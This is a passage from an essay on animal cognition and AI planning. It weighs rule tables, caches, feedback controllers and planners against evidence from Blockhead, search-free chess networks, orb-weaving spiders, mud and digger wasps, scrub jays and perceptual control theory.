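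A critic could object to Blockhead, as Ginsberg did to Nilsson's plan, that the sensors do the hard part. The 152 gates don't include the visual system, and Chapman admits that the program read the blocks' positions and labels directly from the simulated world instead of extracting them from pixels. The most demanding visual operation is finding a block with a given label, but a circuit can do this by comparing that label with the label on each of the 45 blocks, so its size would grow with the number of blocks and not with the number of arrangements. Blockhead's other visual operations are also general, and Chapman cites evidence that human vision has them. The exception is the handling of letters, which Chapman suggests replacing with colours. So Chapman's reply succeeds, and the fruitcake problem gives no reason to think that a system must plan.

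Blockhead may use more moves than necessary, because it puts every obstructing block on the table even when one of them could go straight into place. Chapman also notes that Pengi, which has the same design, works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and fails in some kinds of new situation.

### One rule for many disturbances

Feedback saves storage in a different way, because a feedback controller doesn't need to identify what caused an error. Suppose a heating system keeps a house at 20 degrees. A table that set the heating according to the causes of heat loss and gain would need a line for every combination of them. With 50 outdoor temperatures, 10 wind speeds, five windows that are each open or shut, and zero to nine people indoors, that makes 50 × 10 × 32 × 10 = 160,000 lines. The system would also need sensors for each of these, and would still overheat the house if someone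 left the oven on, which the table doesn't cover.

A thermostat keeps a room warm with two rules: turn the heating on below 20 degrees, and turn it off otherwise. It needs to sense only the room's temperature, because the weather, windows, people and oven all affect that temperature.

These two rules form a small rule table. Any feedback controller with a fixed reference value and no memory is a rule table whose input is the controlled variable. If the reference value can change, the table needs a line for each pair of reference and sensed values, so 100 levels of each would require 10,000 lines. A controller that calculates the difference between the two values doesn't have to store any of those lines.

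Listing a thousand disturbances that an animal resists doesn't show that the animal stores a thousand responses. A single rule could replace them, but only if one kind of output can cancel all the disturbances. More heat makes up for both an open window and a cold wind, but pushing harder doesn't get a rat round a barrier.

### Storing the results of planning

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) gives a more modest account of what universal plans are for. A cache stores answers for reuse, which takes more space but saves time. Schoppers thought this tradeoff worthwhile for an agent that must react quickly, but rejected both extremes of it. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes caches, which cover only some situations and mainly hold the results of earlier planning, from pure reactive plans, which give an action for every situation.

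This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Ginsberg had already accepted in his original article that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely situation, and even for the "vaguely likely ones". He objected to preparing for every possible situation. Nilsson proposed a middle position, in which one of the stored actions could be "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the problem, but thought the table would then be only a compact way to store plans the agent already had.

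Ginsberg illustrated the limits of a cache with the example of a baby who moves blocks. Suppose someone puts the first block in place and goes to fetch the second, and the baby moves the first. The person puts it back, and the baby moves it again. On the third attempt, the person might carry both blocks together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is. A rule model fitted to the first two attempts would predict that the person does the same thing on the third.

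An animal with both a planner and a cache would look like a rule-follower in familiar situations. Its planning would show only when the cache had no answer or the animal noticed that the cached answer was outdated. Ginsberg also suggested that cognitive behaviour differs from other behaviour in that an agent can improve it with more mental effort. A system that only looks up stored actions gains nothing from extra time to think. The criterion is useful but not decisive, because an animal that waits may also gather more information, and rules with internal state may need several steps to reach an answer, as Blockhead does.

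### What cannot be both small and fast

Structure and memory make many problems easy, but there is strong reason to think they cannot make all problems easy. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström replaced Ginsberg's count with a theorem about what plans must achieve. They required that a universal plan never choose an impossible action and that it report success exactly when the agent has reached the goal. They called a plan acceptance-complete if an agent following it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state from which the goal can be reached.

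They then asked whether such a plan could be both small and fast. "Small" means that the plan and its working memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. "Fast" means the same for the time needed to choose each action. The theorem states that if all planning problems had small, fast plans, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes of computational problems, each apparently harder than the one before, and a collapse would mean that no class above the second level was harder than the second. If no such collapse occurs, as is widely conjectured, then some planning problems have no plan that is both small and fast.

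The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle has *n* variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". A solution is a set of values that satisfies every clause. No one had found a method that was fast on all such puzzles. In the planning version, the agent can set each variable once, to true or false, and can tick off a clause when one of its variables has a value that satisfies it. Its goal is to tick off every clause.

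There are at most 8*n*³ possible clauses, and those that a particular puzzle doesn't use are ticked at the start. One domain with one goal therefore covers every puzzle with *n* variables, and only the starting state changes. The agent can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution, and never needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps, which is 8,020 for ten variables. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every puzzle of a given size quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1982 that this would make the hierarchy collapse.

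The problem becomes easy if either the limit on size or the limit on time is removed. If size is unlimited, a designer can work out the best action for every state in advance and store the answers in a decision tree. The agent then finds its action by checking each fact about the world at most once, even if the tree is enormous. If time is unlimited, a small planner can work out the shortest plan again at every step and carry out only its first action.

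Jonsson and Bäckström use a small example to show why that planner has to find the shortest plan. An agent's goal is to turn on switch *p*, and a second switch, *q*, is irrelevant. Whether *q* is on or off, the agent's planner returns a plan to flip *q* and then turn *p* on. Either plan would work if the agent completed it. But the agent carries out one step and then plans again, so it flips *q* forever and never touches *p*. It would succeed if it remembered its first plan and stuck to it.

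The theorem gives planners no advantage over rules, because it covers any mechanism of limited size that must choose quickly, whether it looks up an answer or computes one. If the conjecture is right, an animal that plans will also fail on some solvable problems of this kind, or take too long over them. The theorem concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't show that animals face such problems often. Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading it too negatively, noting that whenever there is a quick way to find the shortest plan, a small and fast universal plan also exists.

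The number of moves also matters. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman that, unless a similar conjecture is false, some block-stacking goals have no small, fast plan that always finds the shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead avoids this difficulty by accepting wasted moves. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, a later paper by Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, lets the plan make random choices and relaxes the definition of completeness accordingly. On the same kind of assumption, small, fast plans are still impossible for planning problems in general, but they exist for a restricted class of problems that is as hard for ordinary planners as the full set.

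### Chess without search

Ginsberg also used chess as an example of a problem whose universal plan would not compress. The plan has to cover every reply an opponent might make, good or bad. Moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. Chess has well over 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so no machine could store a rule for each.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of chess a fixed policy can capture. They took positions from ten million games and had Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, score the legal moves. They then trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers on the resulting examples, about 15 billion in all. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move in the current position and makes the highest-scoring one, without trying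 out any continuations. On the website Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and about 2300 against other programs.

So Ginsberg was too pessimistic about chess. The network is a cache in Schoppers's sense, since its training examples came from a program that searches, but it also plays well in positions that were not among the examples. It failed partly because it has no memory. It sees only the present position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it rated several moves as equally good and could drift between ways of winning without completing any, much like the agent that keeps flipping a switch. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in some of these positions.

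Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers soon matched these results with a network that needed about a thirtieth of the computation. But in 2025 John Schultz and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported that search still made language models trained on board games substantially stronger. Observers also cannot directly see the rules that a trained network follows. Some networks may carry out a kind of planning between input and output, and counting a network's parameters cannot show whether it does.

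### Tables that talk and tables that add

Philosophers have used giant tables to argue that behaviour alone cannot show what kind of mind produced it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Programmers list every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line from it. Philosophers often call this machine "Blockhead" after Block. It is unrelated to Chapman's program and almost opposite in design, since it only looks up stored replies.

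Block held that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He extended the argument to a robot whose sense organs register only finitely many patterns, so that programmers could in principle fill in a table of its input histories. The robot would match everything a person can do without any of the processing that goes on in a person. The same argument applies to goals, since such a table could reproduce the behaviour of an animal that wants food without wanting anything itself.

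In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replied that such tables cannot exist. Levesque imagined a person who cannot add, sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and the rest to find the printed sum, giving correct answers without adding. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered about the largest anyone could build, would contain the answer to a random list with a probability of only 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

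A pamphlet would be enough if it contained a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorised this pamphlet would really be adding. When a table of answers is too large to store, the only alternative is to split the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results. Any procedure that does this for all such lists deserves to be called addition.

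This may be right about addition, but it does not apply to planning. Levesque mentions a multiplication method, published in 1962, that needs far fewer steps for long numbers than the one taught in schools. Both methods are compact and give the same answers, so we can't tell which one a system uses just from knowing that it is compact. Levesque counts both as multiplication, but whether an animal plans or follows rules is a question about the method. Chapman's program shows that a compact system can build the right stack without planning.

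Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation Block's machine could keep up under the laws of physics. Shieber assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, which gives 16.7 bits a second. The number of different conversations therefore doubles 16.7 times, or grows about 100,000-fold, with every second of the test. The longest test that a store of *S* bits can support, in seconds, is:

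*t* = log₂ *S* / 16.7

Shieber imagined a store that filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. Even this store could hold enough answers for only about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. Because a signal has to cross the store to fetch an answer, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, at a density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would hold enough for less than six seconds.

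The same arithmetic applies to animals. Suppose a rat has only 20 independent yes-or-no sensors and reads them ten times a second. The number of possible input histories doubles 200 times every second. A table with an entry for each history would outgrow Shieber's universe-sized store of about 2⁶¹⁰ bits in just over three seconds.

Shieber concludes that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, but whether it does depends on the claim it targets. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary case can count against a definition even if nobody could build it. However, someone judging an actual animal can ignore machines larger than the universe, so Shieber's argument is sound in that case and rules out the giant table. It does not rule out any of the smaller mechanisms that might have produced the behaviour.

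### Which systems the storage objection defeats

The objection works against a table with an entry for every history of inputs, except over very short periods or with very few inputs. It also works against a table with a separate rule for every combination of many independent inputs, and a controller that stores a response to each possible mixture of disturbances. It does not work against rules with variables, rules with a few stored facts, feedback controllers, caches of earlier planning or trained networks, because all of these can cover far more situations than they have parts. So an argument that an animal must have a goal because it would otherwise need too many rules fails unless it also addresses these compact alternatives.

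How a rule model grows is more informative than its size at any one time. Suppose an experimenter can place barriers at any of ten points in a rat's maze, which allows 2¹⁰ or 1,024 layouts. A modeller who adds a new rule for each layout is compiling a table. A much shorter model might have a single rule, "keep a wall on your right". If all the walls connect to the outer wall, this rule leads from the entrance to an exit in every layout that has a way through, though often by a long route. A rat that took the shortest path in nearly every layout, including layouts it had only just explored, would rule out the wall-following model. The modeller could then have the rules store whether each of the ten barriers is present, and add a procedure that uses this information to compare routes. This model would be small enough to fit in a rat's brain, but it would predict the results of possible actions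 and choose between them, as a planner does.

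## Building a rule model of an animal and testing it on new cases

To test whether a rat follows rules, a modeller can write the rules down and check whether they predict what the rat does next. The modeller first lists what the rat can sense, because a rat cannot follow a rule about a barrier it cannot detect. The modeller then writes the rules and specifies any information they need to store, such as which paths the rat has found blocked. Most rule models also contain adjustable numbers, such as how many dead ends a rat enters before it gives up, and the modeller chooses values that fit part of the observations. The modeller then keeps the rules and numbers fixed and uses the model to predict cases not used in the fitting.

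When a model is flexible, its match to the original observations is weak evidence for it, because it would have matched other observations just as well. Suppose an experimenter records whether a rat turns left or right in ten maze layouts. A model with a separate rule for each layout can fit all 1,024 possible records, so its fit is no evidence about this rat. A model with one rule and nothing to adjust fits only one of those records, so a match with the rat's actual record would be hard to explain by luck.

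Adding a rule after each failure turns the one-rule model into the ten-rule model. If the rat turns right in an eleventh layout where the model predicted left, the modeller can add an exception, just as they could if the model had predicted right and the rat had turned left. If the modeller always does this, no result can count against the model. Revising the model is still legitimate if the modeller then treats the eleventh layout as fitting data and tests the revised model on new layouts. The new cases should also be ones where a rival goal-based model predicts something different, as the hologram was for the blue-shooting robot.

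### Orb webs

An orb web suits this method because its threads record a long series of the spider's decisions. The garden cross spider, *Araneus diadematus*, builds a frame, fills it with spokes, and lays a temporary spiral from the centre outwards. It then works back inwards, laying the sticky spiral that catches prey and cutting away the temporary one. It does this mainly by touch, so it has no overall view of the web.

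Vollrath and Krink (2020), in *Spider webs inspiring soft robotics*, describe a virtual spider called Theseus that builds webs by following condition-action rules. In each cycle, it crawls along existing threads and then attaches or removes one. The program tests the conditions of every rule and carries out the actions of the rules whose conditions hold. The conditions depend on the direction of gravity and on things near the spider, such as where the spokes are and how far away the last turn of the sticky spiral is. The threads already laid provide much of the memory the task requires, as the scent trail did for the alternating rat.

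Some of Theseus's parameters came from simulated evolution rather than from measuring webs. In *Analysing Spider Web-building Behaviour with Rule-based Simulations and Genetic Algorithms*, Krink and Vollrath (1997) stored the rule parameters in artificial genes and let a population of virtual spiders evolve in a simulated habitat. They then compared the best webs with real ones built in the laboratory, and the spiral spacing, web eccentricity and hub height largely matched. This is better evidence than a direct fit would be, although the modellers still had some freedom because they could adjust the habitat. When the virtual webs adapted poorly, Krink and Vollrath took this as a sign that they had assumed something wrong about the spider.

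In real webs, the spacing of the sticky spiral matches that of the temporary spiral. *Emergent Properties in the Behavior of a Virtual Spider Robot* (1998) reports that the virtual webs also had this property, although no rule specified it. It was apparently a by-product of rules about neighbouring threads. Local rules are therefore enough to produce the overall design of a normal web, but unusual cases are needed to test whether the spider uses those rules.

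Garden spiders that lose a leg can grow a shorter, stubbier one and build working webs with it on the day it appears. Since the spider measures some distances with its front legs, a model of its rules should predict how a short leg changes the web. In *A virtual robot to model the use of regenerated legs* (1999), Krink and Vollrath report that their first model failed this test because it built the typical web of an intact spider. They watched real spiders again and added a rule about leg posture. With two front legs at half length, the revised Theseus built webs that still worked but had a less regular spiral, like the real spiders' webs. By the standard above, the failure is informative but the later success is much less so, because Krink and Vollrath had already used observations of short-legged spiders to revise the model.

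Frames of different shapes provide a new test of the model. *Optimal area use in orb webs of the spider Araneus diadematus* (2000) reports that when Krink and Vollrath moved spiders from a square frame to one twice as long as it was wide, the webs kept their general geometry but the sticky spiral covered less area. In a frame three times as long as it was wide, the spiders changed other properties of the web and lost no further area. A frozen model that only shrinks the spiral to fit the frame would reproduce the first change but not the second.

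Webs built in weightlessness can show whether a model includes all the inputs a spider uses. *Spiders in space* reports that orbiting spiders went through the usual building sequence, as most models would predict. Their webs were either roughly round or had the hub near the edge towards the top of the habitat, never near any other edge. If the spiders relied only on gravity for direction, the off-centre hubs should have been displaced in all directions. The spiders must have used another cue, perhaps light, to tell which way was up, and a model without that cue cannot correctly predict these webs.

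Tracking a spider while it builds gives a modeller the order of its moves as well as the finished web. *Dynamic environments do not appear to constrain spider web building behaviour* describes photographing spiders about every ten seconds, some in frames that a machine kept moving. The motion did not change the total building time or the distance the spiders covered. Frame-by-frame tracking of the legs of another orb-weaver, *Uloborus diversus*, shows that it uses similar movements at every stage but in different sequences. A statistical model could identify most stages from the movements alone, but it confused the first tangle of threads with the laying of the spokes. A rule model of this spider would therefore need to include the spider's position on the web or a record of the stage it had reached.

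### The mud wasp's second funnel

The biologist W. H. Thorpe thought that a wasp compares its growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one, which would be a reference value for a whole structure. Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, tested this idea by damaging the nests of an Australian species of *Paralastor*.

The wasp digs a hole in the ground and builds a mud funnel over the entrance, shaped like an upside-down J with a bell at the end. The funnel is so smooth inside that parasitic wasps fall out of it. Smith divided the work into five stages: a straight stem about 3 cm high, a curve that turns the opening towards the ground, a flange, a widening of the flange on one side, and the walls of the bell.

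| What Smith did | Wasps | What the wasps did |
|---|---|---|
| Broke nearly finished funnels back to an earlier stage | 12 | All rebuilt them |
| Put a nearly finished funnel on a stem just begun | 4 | Three completed it; one destroyed it and sealed the nest |
| Twice buried the growing stem in 15 mm of soil | 4 | All reached within 4 mm of their earlier height above ground |
| Raised the soil by 15 to 30 mm after the curve had begun | 4 | All carried on until the bell hit the ground |
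| Tilted the stem so that its opening was vertical | 3 | All extended the curve to the usual angle |
| Moulded a false curve low on a cut stem | 5 | Three built a bell there; two first lengthened the stem |
| Made a hole in the neck of a nearly finished funnel | 4 | All began a second funnel over the hole |

Smith explained the results with a rule model in which the wasp, before adding each pellet of mud, checks for the stimulus that starts the next stage. If it is absent, the wasp checks for the stimulus for its current stage and, if that is present, continues. If that is missing too, the wasp searches the nest for any of the five stimuli and resumes from there. The stem's height above ground starts the curve, and an opening about 20° from horizontal starts the flange. Smith inferred the remaining stimuli by analogy.

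During the first stage, the wasp behaves like a feedback controller for height, and each wasp has its own reference value. When Smith twice broke off one wasp's 44 mm funnel, the wasp rebuilt it to 42 mm and then 43 mm. Another wasp rebuilt its 25 mm funnel to 26 mm and then 23 mm. But once the curve has begun, the wasp no longer responds to height. It builds a bell straight into the soil, although wasps of this species can demolish a funnel and do so whenever they finish a nest. This is strong evidence against the idea that an image of the whole funnel guides the wasp throughout, and Smith's rules explain it well.

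The double funnels are the more famous result but the weaker evidence. On Smith's account, a hole in the neck triggers a new stem because it resembles the hole in the ground. But these wasps couldn't plug the hole, because they work from the inside while gripping the rim with their hind legs, and the hole was too far in to reach. A fifth wasp, whose funnel was unusually narrow, braced its legs against the walls and filled the hole. Four others plugged similar holes when their funnels were at an earlier stage of building. The wasps that built second funnels also hesitated, one of them for 20 hours. And a funnel over the hole might keep parasites out of it, so a wasp with that goal would also have a reason to build one.

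Smith wrote the model after the experiments and fitted it to their results. To explain how wasps plug holes at all, Smith also suggested separate repair behaviours, each triggered by a particular kind of damage. This suggestion is hard to test because it could cover almost any repair. But the core of the model does make new predictions. For example, if a wasp judges height from the ground, digging soil away from a half-built stem should make the wasp start the curve early.

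### What digger wasps do when someone moves the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is much better known for rigid behaviour. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again, and she will do this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless routine.

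Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, and Hofstadter from a 1968 book in which Wooldridge repeated it almost word for word. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, mentions a contrary result in the same paragraph. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had found that one wasp skipped the inspection after they had moved her prey four times. She skipped it after four moves again the next day, and after seven on the last day of the experiment.

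In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke the loop and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Of the 14 wasps she retested, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

A model in which each step simply triggers the next wrongly predicts that no wasp will stop repeating the inspection. A modeller could add a rule that the wasp skips the inspection after *n* repetitions, but *n* would have to be four or seven for the Peckhams' wasp, up to 20 in another species, and more than 40 for some of Fabre's. The rule fits any result unless the modeller can specify in advance what determines *n*.

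The wasps that stayed in the loop don't prove that *Sphex* lacks a goal either. Brockmann thought re-entering was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied a related genus in the 1950s, found that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they would have to learn a new movement to skip it. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

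### Scrub jays and stress

Western scrub jays bury food and steal what other jays have buried. A jay that has buried worms in front of another bird often digs them up later, in private, and hides them elsewhere. Some researchers think the jay understands that the other bird knows where the food is. Others think it has learned rules, but critics complain that every new finding seems to need a new rule.

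van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, built a virtual jay to meet that complaint. It has one learned preference, which is to bury food far from onlookers. Everything else follows from stress and memory errors. A watched jay is stressed and often digs up a worm it has just buried, with a probability of 0.6 in the first simulated experiment, and hides it again. It therefore remembers burying food in places that are now empty. Hours later, on its own, it searches some of those places and finds nothing. For each tray it compares its memories of failed and successful searches:

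*S* = *F* / (*F* + *G*)

Here *F* is the combined strength of the jay's memories of failure in that tray, and *G* is the combined strength of its memories of success. Whenever the jay digs up a worm and *S* is above 0.6, it hides the worm again. If it has ten equally strong memories, it hides the worm again only when at least seven are of failure.

The virtual jays re-cached more after an onlooker had watched them, and more after a dominant onlooker than a subordinate one. They also moved a larger share of the worms they had buried close to the onlooker, although they remembered nothing about who had watched or from where. This happened because a jay that avoids the tray near the onlooker puts few worms in it, so it more often fails to find worms there and becomes more stressed about that tray.

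The match by itself proves little, because van der Vaart and colleagues tuned several of the program's eight numerical settings to the results they wanted to reproduce, judging the outcome by five patterns. The patterns did survive moderate changes to the settings. But the model did not cover some other findings, for example that jays keep track of which onlooker saw which cache, and that only jays with experience of stealing re-cache. For each of these, van der Vaart and colleagues suggested an extra assumption about stress, and adding assumptions to fit individual findings makes a model harder to prove wrong.

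Unlike Smith, they then published four predictions. Jays that re-cache more in private must already have re-cached more while burying the food. Jays must begin re-caching only after several failed searches. They must move a larger share of food from emptier trays. Any source of stress, social or not, must increase re-caching.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last of these on eight jays. Each jay received 20 peanuts and buried an average of 13.7, all of which the experimenters secretly removed. The jay then received 40 new peanuts, a new tray, and either the robbed tray or one in which it had never had anything to bury. Jays that discovered the theft buried no more peanuts than jays that had lost nothing (*p* = 0.73). They put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray, which shows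 that they had noticed the loss.

This result counts against the idea that stress creates a general urge to bury food. It is weaker evidence against the program, because the virtual jay considers re-caching only when it has just dug up a worm, so it would never re-cache anything in a tray that someone had completely emptied. Van der Vaart and colleagues had suggested removing only some of the food. A test of eight birds could also have missed a modest difference.

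Thom and Clayton's other experiment is stronger evidence against the stress model. The same jays buried peanuts twice in the same tray, once in front of another bird and once in private, and the experimenters marked each set with a different pattern of dots. Later, alone, the jays retrieved a larger share of the peanuts they had buried in front of the other bird (*p* = 0.031 on a one-tailed test) and re-cached more of them (*p* = 0.010). In the model, stress attaches to a whole tray, so the model doesn't predict that a jay would pick out those peanuts. The stress model as published is therefore probably wrong. But the rule "if you buried this while another bird was watching, move it" would account for the new result. A jay could follow that rule by remembering the circumstances of each burial, without any idea of what the other bird knows.

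### The logical problem

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Derek Penn have argued that a rule of this kind is always available. Their target was research on mindreading, which means predicting what others will do from information about their mental states. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the argument, which philosophers such as Robert Lurz call the "logical problem". Suppose a chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant rival can see. It may reason from an observable situation *s* to a mental state *c*, and from there to the rival's behaviour *b*:

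*s* → *c* → *b*

A chimpanzee could predict a rival's behaviour in two steps: the rival's eyes point at the food, so the rival sees it, and because the rival sees it, the rival will take it. But a chimpanzee that knows both steps could skip the middle one and follow the rule that rivals take food in their line of gaze. It would make the same prediction either way. Povinelli and Penn conclude that the usual experiments cannot provide evidence of mindreading, whatever their results.

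Halina accepts that no single experiment can exclude the shorter rule, but replies that the same is true of every theory about something unobservable. The philosopher Carl Hempel made this point about science in 1958, arguing that if a theoretical term successfully connects some observations with others, a law that connects them directly could replace it. Scientists deal with this by varying the circumstances. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see the food when its eyes are closed, its head is turned away or an opaque barrier is in the way. If these situations share nothing observable, the best explanation of the common response is that the chimpanzee groups them by what the rival can see.

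Lurz suggests that the cases share something, since in each the rival has no direct line of gaze to the food. Halina agrees that a common cue would undermine the evidence, but argues that experimenters have controlled for such cues. In one study, for example, the chimpanzees had no looking behaviour to go on when judging whether a rival would be able to see. Without a common cue, the sceptic has only a list of separate rules. Halina, citing Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, objects that sceptics extend this list only after each new result.

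The objection is fair for any rule model whose author never commits to a fixed version, but not for the stress model of the jays, which made risky predictions and lost support when they were tested. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes attributes part of the field's trouble to the difficulty of thinking of alternatives to full mindreading, and detailed rule models are one way to supply them.

A rule such as "at this junction, when hungry, go right" can explain any single success without a goal, so a goal model has to predict many different actions in advance to be supported.

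### Whether simplicity can break a tie

When two models fit equally well, psychologists often appeal to Morgan's canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under the canon, they should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. This is a reasonable precaution against reading human thoughts into animals, but it is a default assumption and adds no evidence for either model. Morgan later allowed that the canon does not exclude a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the species has it. If a jay had proved able to plan in other tests, researchers could reasonably attribute planning to it in a new one, even if a simpler explanation also fit.

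Applying the canon also requires agreement on which explanation is lower. Replacing 20 rules with one goal may shorten the list, but the animal then needs a way to work out how to reach the goal, which takes more machinery than following the rules. Van der Vaart and colleagues called their model simple because it had one learned rule and no mental states. Thom and Clayton replied that if burying food and moving it have partly different motives, as their results suggest, the model loses that simplicity.

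Simplicity counts in a model's favour when it limits what the model can fit. The one-rule model of the ten mazes deserved more credit than the ten-rule model because a random record would have contradicted it 999 times in 1,000. A goal-based model deserves the same credit only if the modeller names the goal before seeing the record, because a goal chosen afterwards, like a utility function, can be made to fit any record.

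A shorter model may also predict behaviour that a longer one does not. Suppose a chimpanzee treats six situations as ones in which a rival cannot see, and responds to each in four ways. Rules linking each situation directly to each response would require 6 × 4 = 24 links. If all six situations instead feed into one internal variable that controls the four responses, 6 + 4 = 10 links are enough. An experimenter can test for this variable by training the chimpanzee to give just one of the responses in a seventh situation. The other three responses should then appear without training if the variable exists and the training has linked the new situation to it, but not if the links are separate.

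The same test would work for a rat with several ways of getting food. A positive result would be evidence against a model made of separate rules, but it would not show that the shared variable is a goal, because a stored value such as hunger level can also control many responses at once.

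## Disturbing a result to see whether the animal restores it

If a feedback controller produces an animal's behaviour, the animal's actions should vary with disturbances to the result, while the result itself stays nearly the same. Smith's mud wasps fit this description in the first stage of building, when they rebuilt broken stems to almost their original height. An experimenter can look for other controllers by disturbing a result and checking whether the animal restores it.

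### A candle that seems to cool the room

Suppose a thermostat is heating a room in winter, and someone puts a candle next to its sensor. The candle warms the sensor, the thermostat cuts the heating, and the rest of the room gets colder, while the temperature at the sensor hardly changes. Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist, uses this example to show how a controller can mislead an observer. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat would conclude that candles cool rooms, and would find it odd that the temperature nearest the flame barely changed. More data on candles and rooms would confirm the pattern without explaining it.

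A thermostat looks like a simple stimulus-response device on a workbench, where an experimenter can set the sensor to any temperature. In a house, its switch also changes the temperature that the sensor measures next.

### Powers's procedure

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, built a general theory of behaviour, called perceptual control theory, on loops of this kind. In a 1973 book, he proposed that animals control what they sense rather than what they do. A driver in gusty wind, for example, moves the steering wheel irregularly but keeps the view of the centre line much the same. Powers arranged the loops in a hierarchy, which he expected to have no more than ten or twelve levels in humans. On this theory, learning changes the loops themselves instead of attaching responses to stimuli.

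To apply the theory, an experimenter has to find out which variables an animal controls. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, describes a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. In slightly condensed form, the steps are:

1. Choose a variable that the animal might be controlling, such as its distance from a rival.
2. Predict how much a disturbance would change the variable if nothing resisted.
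3. Apply disturbances of different sizes and in different directions.
4. Measure the actual change. If it is about as large as predicted, the animal is not controlling this variable.
5. If the change is much smaller, find out what opposes the disturbance and check that it is the animal's own action.
6. Find the sense that detects the variable and block it. The animal should then lose control.

Powers illustrates the steps with an imaginary statue that barely tilts when someone pushes it. If an iron rod is propping it up, the prediction was wrong, and nothing is controlling the statue. But suppose the base tilts under each push by just enough to keep the statue upright. The investigator covers a nearby photocell, but this only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still barely tilts when pushed. Disconnecting four strain gauges in the base lets it tilt. The system was sensing where the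 load fell on the base, although an onlooker would have guessed that it was sensing the statue's angle.

Similar mistakes are easy to make with animals, because many variables change together. *Behavioral Variability in the Service of Constancy* (Bell, 2014) cites research indicating that people and dogs running to catch a ball keep its path at a constant angle on the retina. They can reach the ball this way without predicting where it will land. An observer might instead think they are controlling their distance from a predicted landing place.

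Powers also describes an experiment that readers could run on a home computer. Three cursors drift from side to side on a screen, each moved by its own slow, hidden disturbance. A handle moves all three at once, the middle one in the opposite direction to the others. The person picks one cursor and holds it still for about a minute.

For the chosen cursor, the handle's position is almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a typical correlation of 0.995. The correlation between the handle and the cursor is only about 0.1. Anyone who used these correlations to find the cause of the hand movements would choose the disturbance and dismiss the cursor, even though the person can see only the cursor. The recordings for the other cursors lack the mirror pattern, so an onlooker can tell which cursor the person chose. Covering that cursor with a strip of cardboard should end the person's control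 of it.

This experiment refutes the practice of treating whatever correlates best with a response as its stimulus. It does not prove, as Powers thought it could, that all the life sciences had been using the wrong model. A person who applied two condition-action rules many times a second, "if the cursor is left of the mark, nudge it right" and its mirror image, would produce much the same correlations.

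### Measuring how much the result moves

The loop equation from the comparison of models shows what to measure. Writing *x* for the controlled variable and *G* for the overall strength of the loop, it becomes:

*x* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

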